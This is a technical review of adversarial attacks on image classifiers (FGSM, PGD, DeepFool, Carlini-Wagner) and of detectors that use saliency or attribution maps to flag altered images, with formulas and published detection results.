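# Detecting adversarial images with saliency maps

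## Adversarial images, attribution maps and detectors

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually by an amount too small to notice, so that an image classifier mislabels it. An attribution map, or saliency map, gives each pixel or region of a picture a score for how much it contributed to the classifier's output. Since 2017, researchers have used these maps to detect adversarial images, hoping that an altered picture that looks normal to a person will still produce an abnormal map. A detector computes the map, measures a property of it, and rejects the picture if the measurement falls outside the usual range.

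### Class scores and probabilities

The classifier that the attacker wants to fool, the target classifier, is almost always a neural network. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the usual notation. An image $x$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per pixel in a grey picture and three per pixel in a colour one. The network turns this list into one unbounded number per class, the class scores or logits $Z(x)_i$. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

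$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The probabilities sum to 1, and the label $C(x)$ is the class with the largest one.

Whether an attack or a map uses scores or probabilities matters because probabilities barely change with the scores once the network is confident. With two classes, increasing the winner's lead in score from 10 to 20 raises its probability only from 0.99995 to 0.999999998. A method that relies on small changes in probability therefore has very little information to use.

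Most of the experiments use one of three image collections. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, each 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. MNIST is by far the easiest of the three. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) cautions against judging a defence on MNIST alone, because its security properties seem to differ from those of CIFAR-10.

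### Adversarial images and the perturbation budget

Christian Szegedy and colleagues first reported that tiny changes to an image could change the label a network gives it. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives the altered image $x'$ any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label $t$ in advance and succeeds only if the network assigns it, so that $C(x') = t$.

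The altered image must also stay within a maximum distance of the original, called the perturbation budget. Three distance measures are common. $L_0$ counts the pixels that changed. $L_2$ is Euclidean distance, which can stay small when many pixels each change a little. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of $\epsilon$ lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to $\epsilon$. None of these matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner concede.

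*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes have an effect. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, and the attacker moves every value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The effect grows with the number of values, even though the change to each one stays fixed. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at $\epsilon = 0.007$ the score moves by about 1,054 average weights. Changing one value from black to full brightness would move it by about one. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

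### Four attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, applies this reasoning in one step. It takes the gradient of the training loss $J$, a number that is large when the network gets the true label $y$ wrong, and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

On MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.25$, it gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a deeper network one of 89.4%.

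Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats that step with a smaller step size $\alpha$, recomputing the gradient each time and pulling the image back inside the budget whenever it strays out:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the projection back onto the allowed set of images. The basic iterative method (BIM) is closely related to PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD, which is why PGD became a standard test.

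*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest change that alters an image's label, without a fixed budget. It treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current image, steps to that flat boundary, and repeats until the label changes. With two classes, where the sign of a function $f$ decides the label, each step is $-f(x)\,\nabla f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2$. The total change is then enlarged by 2% to push the image across the boundary. On ImageNet, the resulting changes were about a tenth the size of FGSM's.

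The Carlini-Wagner attack also seeks a small change, but poses the search as one optimisation for a chosen wrong label $t$:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term keeps the image close to the original. The second term falls as the score of $t$ rises above all the others, and stops falling once $t$ leads by $\kappa$. The attacker finds the constant $c$ by binary search. With $\kappa = 0$, the image only just crosses into the wrong class. A larger $\kappa$ makes the classifier more confident in the wrong class but requires a larger change to the image.

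A detector may do well on one of these attacks and badly on another. FGSM and PGD increase the loss within a given perturbation limit, which often moves the image far past the decision boundary into the wrong class. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so the image stays close to the boundary, where the network's scores for the two classes are nearly equal. The Carlini-Wagner attack can produce either kind of image, depending on $\kappa$.

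### Five ways to compute a map

An attribution method takes an image and a class $c$ and returns a score for each pixel or region. *ML-LOO* (2019), which uses such scores to detect adversarial images, defines the output as a vector $\phi(x)$ with the same shape as the image.

The gradient map is the oldest method in use here and the cheapest. Its score for pixel $i$ is the derivative of the class score,

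$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{\partial Z(x)_c}{\partial x_i},$$

or the absolute value of that derivative. One backward pass through the network yields the whole map. FGSM needs almost the same computation, with the loss in place of the class score. The weakness of the gradient map is that it is strictly local. If the score has levelled off near $x$, a pixel can be essential to the decision and still have a derivative near zero.

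Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging derivatives along a straight line from a reference image $x^0$, often plain black, to the image itself:

$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x^0_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial Z_c\big(x^0 + a(x - x^0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, da$$

The scores then add up exactly to the difference between the class scores at $x$ and $x^0$. In practice, programs replace the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 points, according to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026).

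Grad-CAM works on regions. A convolutional network's last convolutional layer holds a stack of small grids $A^k$, each recording where some learned pattern appears in the image. Grad-CAM gives each grid a weight $\alpha_k$, the average over the grid of the derivative of the class score with respect to its cells, and adds the grids up:

$$\phi(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so only evidence for the class remains. The result is a coarse heat map, which is then enlarged to the size of the image.

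A leave-one-out map needs no gradients. Its rule is to blank pixel $i$, run the classifier again, and record how far the probability of the class falls:

$$\phi_i(x) = F(x)_c - F(x_{(i)})_c$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the image with that pixel replaced by a reference value such as zero. It is the one-pixel case of occlusion, which slides a larger patch over the image. The price is one run of the network per pixel, or 784 runs for an MNIST digit.

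Finally, a learned deletion mask is itself the solution to an optimisation problem. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel a mask value between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep), where deleting means blurring the pixel or replacing it with noise or a constant colour. They then search for the smallest deletion that destroys the class probability:

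$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda\,\|1 - m\|_1 + F\big(\Phi(x; m)\big)_c$$

$\Phi(x; m)$ is the image after deletion, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for deleting more of it. Each map takes 300 steps of gradient descent. This search resembles an adversarial attack, and without further constraints it becomes one. In one example, the mask formed structured swirls along the rim of a cup, which fooled the network without removing the cup. Fong and Vedaldi therefore penalize rough masks, learn the mask at low resolution and randomly shift the image by a few pixels during the search.

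The five methods can disagree about the same decision without any of them being wrong. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. Integrated gradients give each input 1/2 when the reference is $(0, 0)$, but give the first input 0 and the second 1 when the reference is $(1, 0)$. The gradient is 1 for both inputs, and so is the leave-one-out score if blanking means setting to zero. Sarpong and Commey also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks with real models, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A finding about one kind of map may therefore not hold for another.

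### Which class the map is for

All these formulas need a class $c$. The true class is unknown when a detector runs, so the detector uses the class that the network predicts, $c = C(x)$. Ko and Lim (2021) make this choice explicitly in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*.

For a clean image that the network classifies correctly, the map therefore shows the evidence for the true class. For an adversarial image, it shows the evidence for a wrong class. If an attack makes the network classify a cat as a truck, the detector receives a map of the evidence for "truck". A researcher who has both versions of an image can also compute the other combinations, and *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (2021) compares maps for the true and adversarial classes on both the original and the altered image. These comparisons help explain what an attack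 does, but a deployed detector can't make them because it doesn't have both versions. A clean image that the network misclassifies also gets a map for the wrong class, so such a map doesn't prove that the image was altered.

### From map to decision

Most detectors in this literature follow the same sequence:

1. The target classifier labels the incoming image, giving $c = C(x)$.
2. The detector computes the attribution map for class $c$.
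3. It reduces the map to one number, the detector score $s(x)$, which is higher for more suspicious images.
4. It compares $s(x)$ with a threshold $\tau$. Above the threshold it rejects the image as adversarial. Otherwise it accepts the image, and the label stands.

The designs differ mainly in the third step. Fong and Vedaldi train a second classifier on clean and adversarial maps and use its output as the score. *ML-LOO* uses a statistic that measures how widely the attribution scores spread. Ko and Lim train a small network for each class to reproduce the maps of clean images, and use its reconstruction error as the score, with a separate threshold for each class.

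Setting the threshold $\tau$ requires only clean images. An operator who can tolerate rejecting 5% of clean images computes the score on a few thousand of them and sets $\tau$ to the value that 5% of the scores exceed.

### Measuring the errors

A detector's true positive rate is the share of adversarial images it rejects, and its false positive rate is the share of clean images it rejects. Both are needed to judge a detector, because one that rejects every image has a perfect true positive rate. When Carlini and Wagner tested two published detectors on CIFAR-10, the detectors had to reject 40% of clean images to catch 70% of adversarial ones, which Carlini and Wagner count as a failure.

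When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its error rates look low. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 images are adversarial and that a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. It rejects 95 adversarial images and 4,995 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of the images it rejects are adversarial.

Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Plotting the first against the second for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and papers often report only the area under it, the AUC. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with a tie counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC is useful for comparing detectors without choosing a threshold, but a high value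 can hide poor performance at low false positive rates. For example, if the highest-scoring 5% of clean images outscore every adversarial image, and every adversarial image outscores the other 95%, the AUC is 0.95, but the detector catches no adversarial images at a false positive rate of 1%.

Ko and Lim excluded every attempt that failed to change the label before computing their rates. That seems right, since there is no need to detect an image that doesn't change the classifier's output.

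### What the attacker knows

The same detector can look excellent or useless depending on who is attacking it. Carlini and Wagner separate three cases.

An oblivious attacker, in their terms a zero-knowledge adversary, attacks the target classifier without knowing that a detector exists. This is the weakest test, and a detector that fails it will fail the others. An oblivious attacker may still know everything about the classifier. Ko and Lim, for instance, give the attacker the classifier's parameters and training data, but their test is still oblivious because none of the attacks they run (FGSM, PGD and a variant of PGD with momentum) takes the detector into account.

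A white-box adaptive attacker knows the classifier, the detector and the parameters of both, and designs the attack to fool both at once. The attacker usually writes a new loss function that is low only when the label is wrong and the detector does not flag the image, then runs gradient descent on it as before. Most of the effort goes into writing a good loss function. Carlini and Wagner found that the obvious choice often makes a detector look far more robust than it is. With better choices, they evaded all ten of the detectors they studied, none of which used attribution maps.

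The black-box attacker falls between these, knowing the detector's type and training method but not its parameters or exact training data. Such an attacker can train a substitute on similar data and run a white-box attack against it. The resulting images often work on the real system too, because adversarial images tend to transfer between models. Mądry and colleagues describe another kind of restricted attacker, who can submit images to the classifier and observe its outputs but has no access to its gradients.

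An adaptive attacker trying to evade a detector that uses attribution maps must find an image that stays within the perturbation budget, is misclassified, and has a map that the detector scores below $\tau$. An attack that optimises the label and the map at the same time is called a joint attack.

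## What an attribution map reveals about a tampered image

Papers on detection with saliency maps often conflate two claims. The first is that an adversarial image's map differs from the map of its clean original. The second is that a detector can recognise an adversarial image's map without the original. Only the second is useful for detection, because a detector never has the original.

An attack can change the map of every image and still be hard to detect without the clean version for comparison. Suppose that some property of a map averages 50 over clean images, with a standard deviation of 10, and that an attack always raises it by 1. Someone who has both versions of an image can always identify the adversarial one by its higher value. But a value of 54 from a single image is almost no evidence of whether it was attacked. If the values are normally distributed, a detector that uses only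 this property has an AUC of about 0.53, barely better than guessing. If an attack leaves the map unchanged, no measurement of the map can detect it.

*Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map* (2020) shows how easily the claim that an attack changes an image's map can be confused with the claim that the attack can be detected without the original image. The paper argues for detection partly on the grounds that a small perturbation accumulates through a network's layers and so can change the map, and it illustrates this with the maps of an image and its adversarial version side by side. But the detector it proposes doesn't need the original, because it compares the network's prediction for the incoming image with its prediction for a picture produced from the map. We therefore can't tell from the side-by-side maps whether the detector works.

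### A linear classifier with two pixels

A simple example is a classifier that takes two pixels as input and computes each class score as a weighted sum. The weights for cat are (2, -1) and those for dog are (-1, 2). The image (0.6, 0.5) scores 0.7 for cat and 0.4 for dog, so the label is cat. If an attacker lowers the first pixel by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, the scores swap and the label becomes dog.

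| Image | Pixels | Cat score | Dog score | Label | Gradient map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original cat | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.4 | cat | (2, -1) |
| Altered cat | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.7 | dog | (-1, 2) |
| Genuine dog | (0.2, 0.9) | -0.5 | 1.6 | dog | (-1, 2) |

The gradient of a weighted sum is its weights, so when tampering changes the label from cat to dog, the map switches from the cat weights to the dog weights and every entry changes sign. The maps before and after tampering differ about as much as they could. But the altered cat gets the same map as every genuine dog, so no detector can extract anything from this map beyond the label "dog".

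Changing the attribution method doesn't help much. With a black reference image, integrated gradients give each pixel its weight times its value, so the altered cat gets (-0.5, 1.2) and the genuine dog gets (-0.2, 1.8). Different dogs now have different maps, but dividing a map by the fixed, known weights recovers the pixels, so a detector gains nothing from using the map instead of the image.

### What nonlinear networks add

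In a deep network, the gradient depends on the image as well as on the class. A network built from ReLU units is linear only within small regions of image space, and its gradient can change abruptly between regions. A detector can therefore look for a mismatch between the image and its map, or for unstable gradients near a decision boundary, neither of which occurs in the linear example.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) described the mismatch early on in *Visible Progress on Adversarial Images and a New Saliency Map*. When a network correctly classifies a picture of a tank, the saliency map should concentrate on the gun turret. If an attack makes the network classify a picture of a street as a tank, the map for "tank" may be scattered or uniform, because the street has no turret and the perturbation is usually spread over the whole picture. They suggested this as an idea for a future detector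 but did not test it.

Hendrycks and Gimpel examined ordinary mistakes using their own variant of the gradient map. In one case, the network had classified a desert scene as a lakeside, and the map suggested that it had mistaken lightning for the crest of a wave and the sunlit sky for the shore. If ordinary mistakes usually produce sensible-looking maps and adversarial ones do not, a detector could use the maps to tell them apart. But Hendrycks and Gimpel concede that such maps can be interpreted in various ways.

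A more exact version of the mismatch comes from Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. They define the alignment between an image $x$ and its gradient map as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla Z(x)_c\rangle|}{\|\nabla Z(x)_c\|}$$

where the angle brackets multiply the image and the map pixel by pixel and add up the results. For a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, using the difference between the two scores in place of $Z(x)_c$, the alignment is exactly the distance from the image to the decision boundary. In the two-pixel example, that difference has gradient (3, -3), which has length 4.24, and both the original and the altered cat have an alignment of 0.3/4.24, or 0.07. The attack moved the image from one side of the boundary to the same distance on the other side, so alignment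 can't distinguish them either. It might do better against an attack like DeepFool, which stops just past the boundary, provided that clean images mostly lie further away and that the relation survives in deep networks.

On photographs, the link between an image's distance from a decision boundary and its alignment, meaning how well its saliency map matches it, holds only on average. Etmann and colleagues trained networks of varying robustness, 16 of them on MNIST and a further set on ImageNet, and generated 1,000 adversarial images for each network to estimate how far its images lay from a boundary. Networks with a larger median distance had a higher median alignment, although the effect levelled off on MNIST. For individual images, distance and alignment were strongly correlated on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. The experiment did not compare clean images with adversarial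 ones, but it is discouraging for a detector because a poor match between a photograph and its map is little indication of how close the photograph is to a boundary.

Unstable gradients give the detector a signal, but an odd saliency map doesn't prove that the label is wrong. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) points out that clean high-dimensional images often lie close to decision boundaries too. It also cites experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues in which an imperceptible change moved the map to features no person would consider important, without changing the label.

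Whether a map looks abnormal also depends on the network. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images so that it resists them, changes the maps of clean images. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows noisy gradient maps from a normally trained ResNet50 and sparse ones from adversarially trained versions. Its explanation is that adversarial training in effect penalises the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which pushes many entries towards zero. A noise threshold set for one of these networks would therefore be wrong for another.

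### Does the map add any information?

A map is the output of a fixed calculation. Given the image and the network, anyone can work it out, so it can't contain information that they lack. Information theory calls this the data processing inequality. Let $X$ be the image, $Y$ the fact of whether it is clean or adversarial, and $t$ any calculation on the image, such as computing a map with a fixed network. Then

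$$I(t(X); Y) \le I(X; Y)$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. With unlimited computing power, a detector that reads the raw image could do at least as well as any detector that reads the map.

Real detectors don't have unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore define information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that an observer is able to use:

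$$L(X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big], \qquad \text{usable information} = L(\text{nothing}) - L(X)$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that rule $f$ gives to the right answer, given $X$. The first quantity is the lowest average loss any available rule can reach. The second is how much lower that loss is with $X$ than without it.

Under this definition, a calculation can create usable information. Their example is an encrypted message. With unlimited computation, the encrypted text and the plain text are equally informative about the message's subject, because each determines the other. A person or a language model can predict the subject from the plain text but can infer almost nothing about it from the encrypted text. Decrypting adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it makes the information usable.

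The case for attribution maps has to be of this kind. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only thresholds on a single number, a threshold on some property of the map might separate clean images from adversarial ones, even though no threshold on the brightness of a pixel will. This needs to be tested by experiment, and the result may differ from map to map because computing a map can also discard information. The gradient map in the two-pixel example discards everything except the label. One fair check on a map-based detector is to train a similar detector directly on the pixels or the class scores. If that detector does just as well, the map is unnecessary.

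### Comparing maps in pairs

Most of the descriptive evidence is paired, and even the paired claim turns out to depend on the attack and the attribution method.

*Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* compares two attacks on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Its gradient maps use guided backpropagation, a variant of backpropagation that discards negative gradients at each ReLU. PGD, which changes every pixel slightly, spreads the gradient map around the object. The pixel attack, which changes a few pixels strongly, produces maps that concentrate on the changed pixels or avoid them. By contrast, the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class stays on the same region under PGD, even though the predicted class is now wrong. The evidence consists of example images that the reader judges by eye, so we can't tell how often these effects occur.

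Two studies measured how much adversarial attacks change Grad-CAM maps. Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*, attacked five networks with FGSM and scored how much the heat maps for the original and adversarial test sets differed in structure. They found a consistent shift in all five. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) made a similar comparison for DeepFool and found that the maps mostly stayed very similar to the originals, though many pairs still differed a lot. The overall similarity fits DeepFool's perturbations, which are much smaller than FGSM's.

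Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, found that the clean and adversarial maps looked the same for every existing method they tried. They attacked a VGG16 network on ImageNet photographs with FGSM, BIM and the Carlini-Wagner attack, then computed each map for whichever class the network predicted. The methods included guided backpropagation, whose maps had visibly changed under PGD in the CIFAR-10 study. The two studies used different networks, image sizes and attacks, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

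Gu and Tresp see a problem when a map still finds the object after an attack, because a map is supposed to explain the network's decision, and the decision has changed. They traced the problem in guided backpropagation by computing maps for two classes on the same photograph, using pictures that contained several kinds of object. The two maps had non-zero values at almost exactly the same pixels. Their average values differed, in some cases by as much as 80% of the larger one, but the usual rescaling of each map before display hides that difference.

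Their remedy is to subtract. In each colour channel, they divide the map $s^k$ for the predicted class by its own total, do the same with the map $s^m$ for a rival class, and keep only the positive part of the difference:

$$D^k = \max\left(0,\; \frac{s^k}{|s^k|} - \frac{s^m}{|s^m|}\right)$$

An attack works by changing which class has the highest score, so it helps to map the difference between two classes' scores. This difference map explains why class $k$ scored higher than class $m$, while an ordinary map explains only where the score of class $k$ came from. On a clean picture of a sheepdog, the difference map highlighted the dog's head, and on adversarial versions it highlighted the background and parts of the body. On a picture of a vulture, it still highlighted the head when the attack failed, but it highlighted the wings when the attack changed the label to "kite".

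Gu and Tresp tested whether these maps located the cause of the error by disturbing the pixels that each map ranked highest in images from the Carlini-Wagner attack. This restored the correct label more often with their maps than with the others. They don't claim this as a defence, and they assume the attacker doesn't know about the method.

This is good evidence for the paired claim but weak evidence for the unpaired one. The map that highlights the vulture's wings looks wrong because we know the bird is a vulture and have seen the other map highlight its head. A detector would have only the network's label, "kite", to judge the map against, and it would not be surprising for the map of a genuine kite to highlight the wings. However, maps that look identical to a person may still differ in ways a trained classifier can detect, although Fong and Vedaldi found gradient maps a poorer input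 for this than learned masks.

### From averages to single images

Yap, Xu and Prabhu, in *On Detecting Adversarial Inputs with Entropy of Saliency Maps*, make the unpaired claim directly. They ran a small network called SqueezeNet on the ImageNet validation set, computed a gradient map for each image (keeping the largest absolute value across the three colour channels), and measured the map's Shannon entropy,

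$$Q = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels with value $i$. They expected clean maps to concentrate on the subject and attacked maps to be more scattered, with higher entropy. The averages came out as follows.

| Images | Mean entropy of the map |
| --- | --- |
| Clean | 15.27 |
| Targeted gradient ascent | 15.46 |
| FGSM, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 15.50 |
| FGSM, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | 15.51 |

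The order is as predicted, and they conclude that lower entropy distinguishes clean images from attacked ones. The differences are only 0.19 to 0.24 bits, at most 1.6% of the clean average, and tripling the FGSM budget adds only 0.01 bits. Much larger differences may not have been possible, because the entropy of a 224 by 224 pixel map can't exceed $\log_2 50{,}176 = 15.61$ bits. The formula also ignores where the pixels are. Shuffling them would leave the entropy unchanged, so a higher value doesn't show that the map is more scattered across the picture.

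Such a gap could separate individual adversarial images from clean ones only if entropy varies little from one clean image to the next, compared with the gap. Yap and colleagues don't report this variation, the number of images, or a detection rate. The table below shows what different amounts of variation would imply for their largest gap, 0.24 bits, assuming that clean and adversarial values follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation.

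| Standard deviation (bits) | AUC | True positive rate at a 5% false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | more than 0.99 | more than 99% |
| 0.10 | 0.96 | 77% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 0.63 | 12% |
| 1.00 | 0.57 | 8% |

So the same pair of averages is compatible with a nearly perfect detector and with a nearly useless one, even if the difference between them is statistically significant. With a standard deviation of 1 bit and 1,000 images of each kind, a gap of 0.24 bits would be more than five standard errors wide. That would be overwhelming evidence that the averages differ, but the detector would still miss 92% of adversarial images.

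Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*, report how far the scores of clean and adversarial images overlap on a measure closely related to the leave-one-out map. They slide a small dark square over a CIFAR-10 image, run the classifier at each position, compute the entropy of the class probabilities each time, and average the results. An image scores near 0 if the classifier labels it confidently wherever the square lies. Adversarial images score higher on average, because covering part of them often disturbs the classifier's prediction.

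The overlap depends heavily on the attack. The next table gives results for a ResNet-18 and a 3 by 3 square. Each set has equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, so guessing would be right half the time. The false positive rates are calculated from the precision and recall that Li and colleagues report. The JSMA attack changes a small number of pixels.

| Attack | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
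| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JSMA | 97% | 4% | 96.5% |
| DeepFool | 89% | 6% | 91.5% |
| FGSM | 98% | 30% | 84% |
| PGD | 70% | 28% | 71% |
| BIM | 56% | 35% | 60.5% |

The gap between DeepFool and the last two attacks, PGD and BIM, is consistent with how far each one pushes an image past the decision boundary. Covering a few pixels can easily restore a DeepFool image's original label, while the label of a PGD or BIM image can be about as stable as a clean image's. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that some attacks remove features of the true class and add features of the new one. Their figures somewhat overstate how well detection would work in practice, because they tried several thresholds for each attack and kept the best result, whereas an operator has to pick one without knowing which attack will be used.

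Clean images contribute to the overlap too. Some score high because the classifier labels them incorrectly or with low confidence, and a weaker classifier has low confidence more often. When Li and colleagues replaced their 96%-accurate ResNet-18 with one that was 80.8% accurate, keeping the same 7 by 7 square, the detector's accuracy across ten attacks fell from 62.5–96% to 52–78%.

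## Training a classifier to recognise the maps of adversarial images

An entropy detector reduces each map to one number, and its designer has to guess in advance that this number will differ for adversarial images. A supervised detector doesn't require that guess. Its designer attacks the target classifier on a few thousand images, computes a map for every clean and every adversarial image, and trains a second classifier to tell the two groups of maps apart. The second classifier can use any pattern that helps, including patterns no person would notice.

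The drawback is that the classifier learns from particular attacks. If every adversarial image in the training set came from FGSM with one perturbation budget, the classifier may learn to recognise only FGSM with that budget. High accuracy on the training attack is therefore the least we should expect. A more informative test measures how far accuracy falls when the attack, its strength or the kind of picture changes.

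### Deletion masks

Fong and Vedaldi ran an early experiment of this kind in 2017. Their map is the learned deletion mask, which blurs as little of the image as possible while destroying the probability of the predicted class. With their safeguards against accidental adversarial attacks included, the search solves

$$\min_m \; \lambda_1\|1-m\|_1 + \lambda_2\sum_u \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[F(\Phi(x_\tau; m))_c\big]$$

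The first term penalises deletion, as before, and the last is the probability of class $c$, now averaged over small random shifts $\tau$ of the image. The middle term penalises differences between neighbouring mask values. With $\beta = 3$, a sudden jump from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while the same change spread over ten equal steps adds only 0.01, so this term favours smooth masks. For GoogLeNet, the target classifier here, the mask is a 28 by 28 grid that the method enlarges to cover the photograph.

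To test the masks as a defence, Fong and Vedaldi attacked ImageNet photographs with what they call a "one-step iterative method", at $\epsilon = 8$. The masks for the adversarial images looked abnormal. They then trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, to tell clean images from adversarial ones using 4,000 masks for the top predicted class, and validated it on 1,000 more. It was 93.6% accurate. Sampling error on 1,000 masks is about 1.5 percentage points either way, so the result is far better than guessing. But if the error rate was the same for both groups, the detector would reject 6.4% of clean images.

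AlexNet did much worse when Fong and Vedaldi trained it on heatmaps from other attribution methods. One plausible reason is that a gradient map shows the effect of a tiny change at one point, while a mask accumulates information over many gradient steps and ends with a deletion large enough to change the output. Blurring also erases fine perturbations, so the easiest way to remove an adversarial label may be to blur the patches where the perturbation matters most, which need not coincide with any object.

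*Model-based Saliency for the Detection of Adversarial Examples* reports the same ranking, finding that learned masks capture the shift an attack causes in an image's important features and gradient maps do not. A model-based method trains a separate network to produce the mask directly instead of taking hundreds of steps per image, which matters for a detector that has to check every incoming image.

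Fong and Vedaldi also applied the masks to 5,000 adversarial images to see what the classifier would predict once the evidence for the wrong label was removed. Its top prediction matched the label it had given the clean image 40.64% of the time, and the true label 37.32% of the time. The label it had given the clean image was always among the top five, but after a mild one-step attack it may often have been there already. Masking only makes sense as a repair once a detector has flagged the image, because on a clean picture of a tank, the mask deletes the evidence for "tank".

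The experiment takes up two paragraphs in a paper about explanation. It tested only one attack, and the attacker didn't take the detector into account. The result supports the claim that masks carry a usable signal, at least for that attack, but it doesn't show whether the detector would work against other attacks or against attackers who adapt to it.

### The image and its gradient map together

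Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) studied transfer more thoroughly in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, using a different input. They stacked the gradient map on the image as extra colour channels, giving an MNIST digit two channels and an ImageNet photograph six. They reasoned that an adversarial image doesn't quite match its map the way a clean image does, and that a detector needs both the image and the map to check this.

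They trained a separate detector for each attack. For MNIST and CIFAR-10 the detectors were small convolutional networks, and for ImageNet they adapted VGG16, a larger network already trained on photographs. The ImageNet experiment used ten randomly chosen classes, to save computation and to avoid trivial successes such as making the network mistake one kind of snake for another. The table gives true positive rates, then false positive rates, in per cent. The two iterative attacks repeat the FGSM step, one under an $L_\infty$ limit and the other under an $L_2$ limit.

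| Images | FGSM | Iterative, $L_\infty$ | Iterative, $L_2$ | Carlini-Wagner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98 / 2 | 98 / 2 | 91 / 9 | 95 / 6 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 90 / 8 | 91 / 9 | 94 / 7 | 84 / 11 |

Detection is almost perfect on MNIST and clearly worse on photographs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset is above 90% for all their attacks, but their figures for the Carlini-Wagner attack on ImageNet are below 90%. The ImageNet test set had only 500 images, so differences of two or three points between attacks there mean little.

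It is unclear how much the gradient map contributed to these results. A simpler detector in the same paper, which used only the target classifier's first-layer activations, had a true positive rate of 99.0%, so the map could improve little against an attacker who ignores the detector. The stronger argument for adding the map is that it might make the detector harder to evade.

### From strong perturbations to mild ones

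The paper's most useful experiment trains a detector on one perturbation strength and tests it on another. The next table shows detection accuracy for FGSM on MNIST at four strengths, from 1 (mildest) to 4.

| Tested at | Trained at 1 | Trained at 2 | Trained at 3 | Trained at 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
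| 4 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A detector trained on the mildest perturbations works at every strength. Its accuracy on the mildest perturbations is 0.95, compared with 0.65 for a detector trained on the strongest. If half of the test images were clean and the second detector accepted nearly all of those, it caught only about 30% of the adversarial ones.

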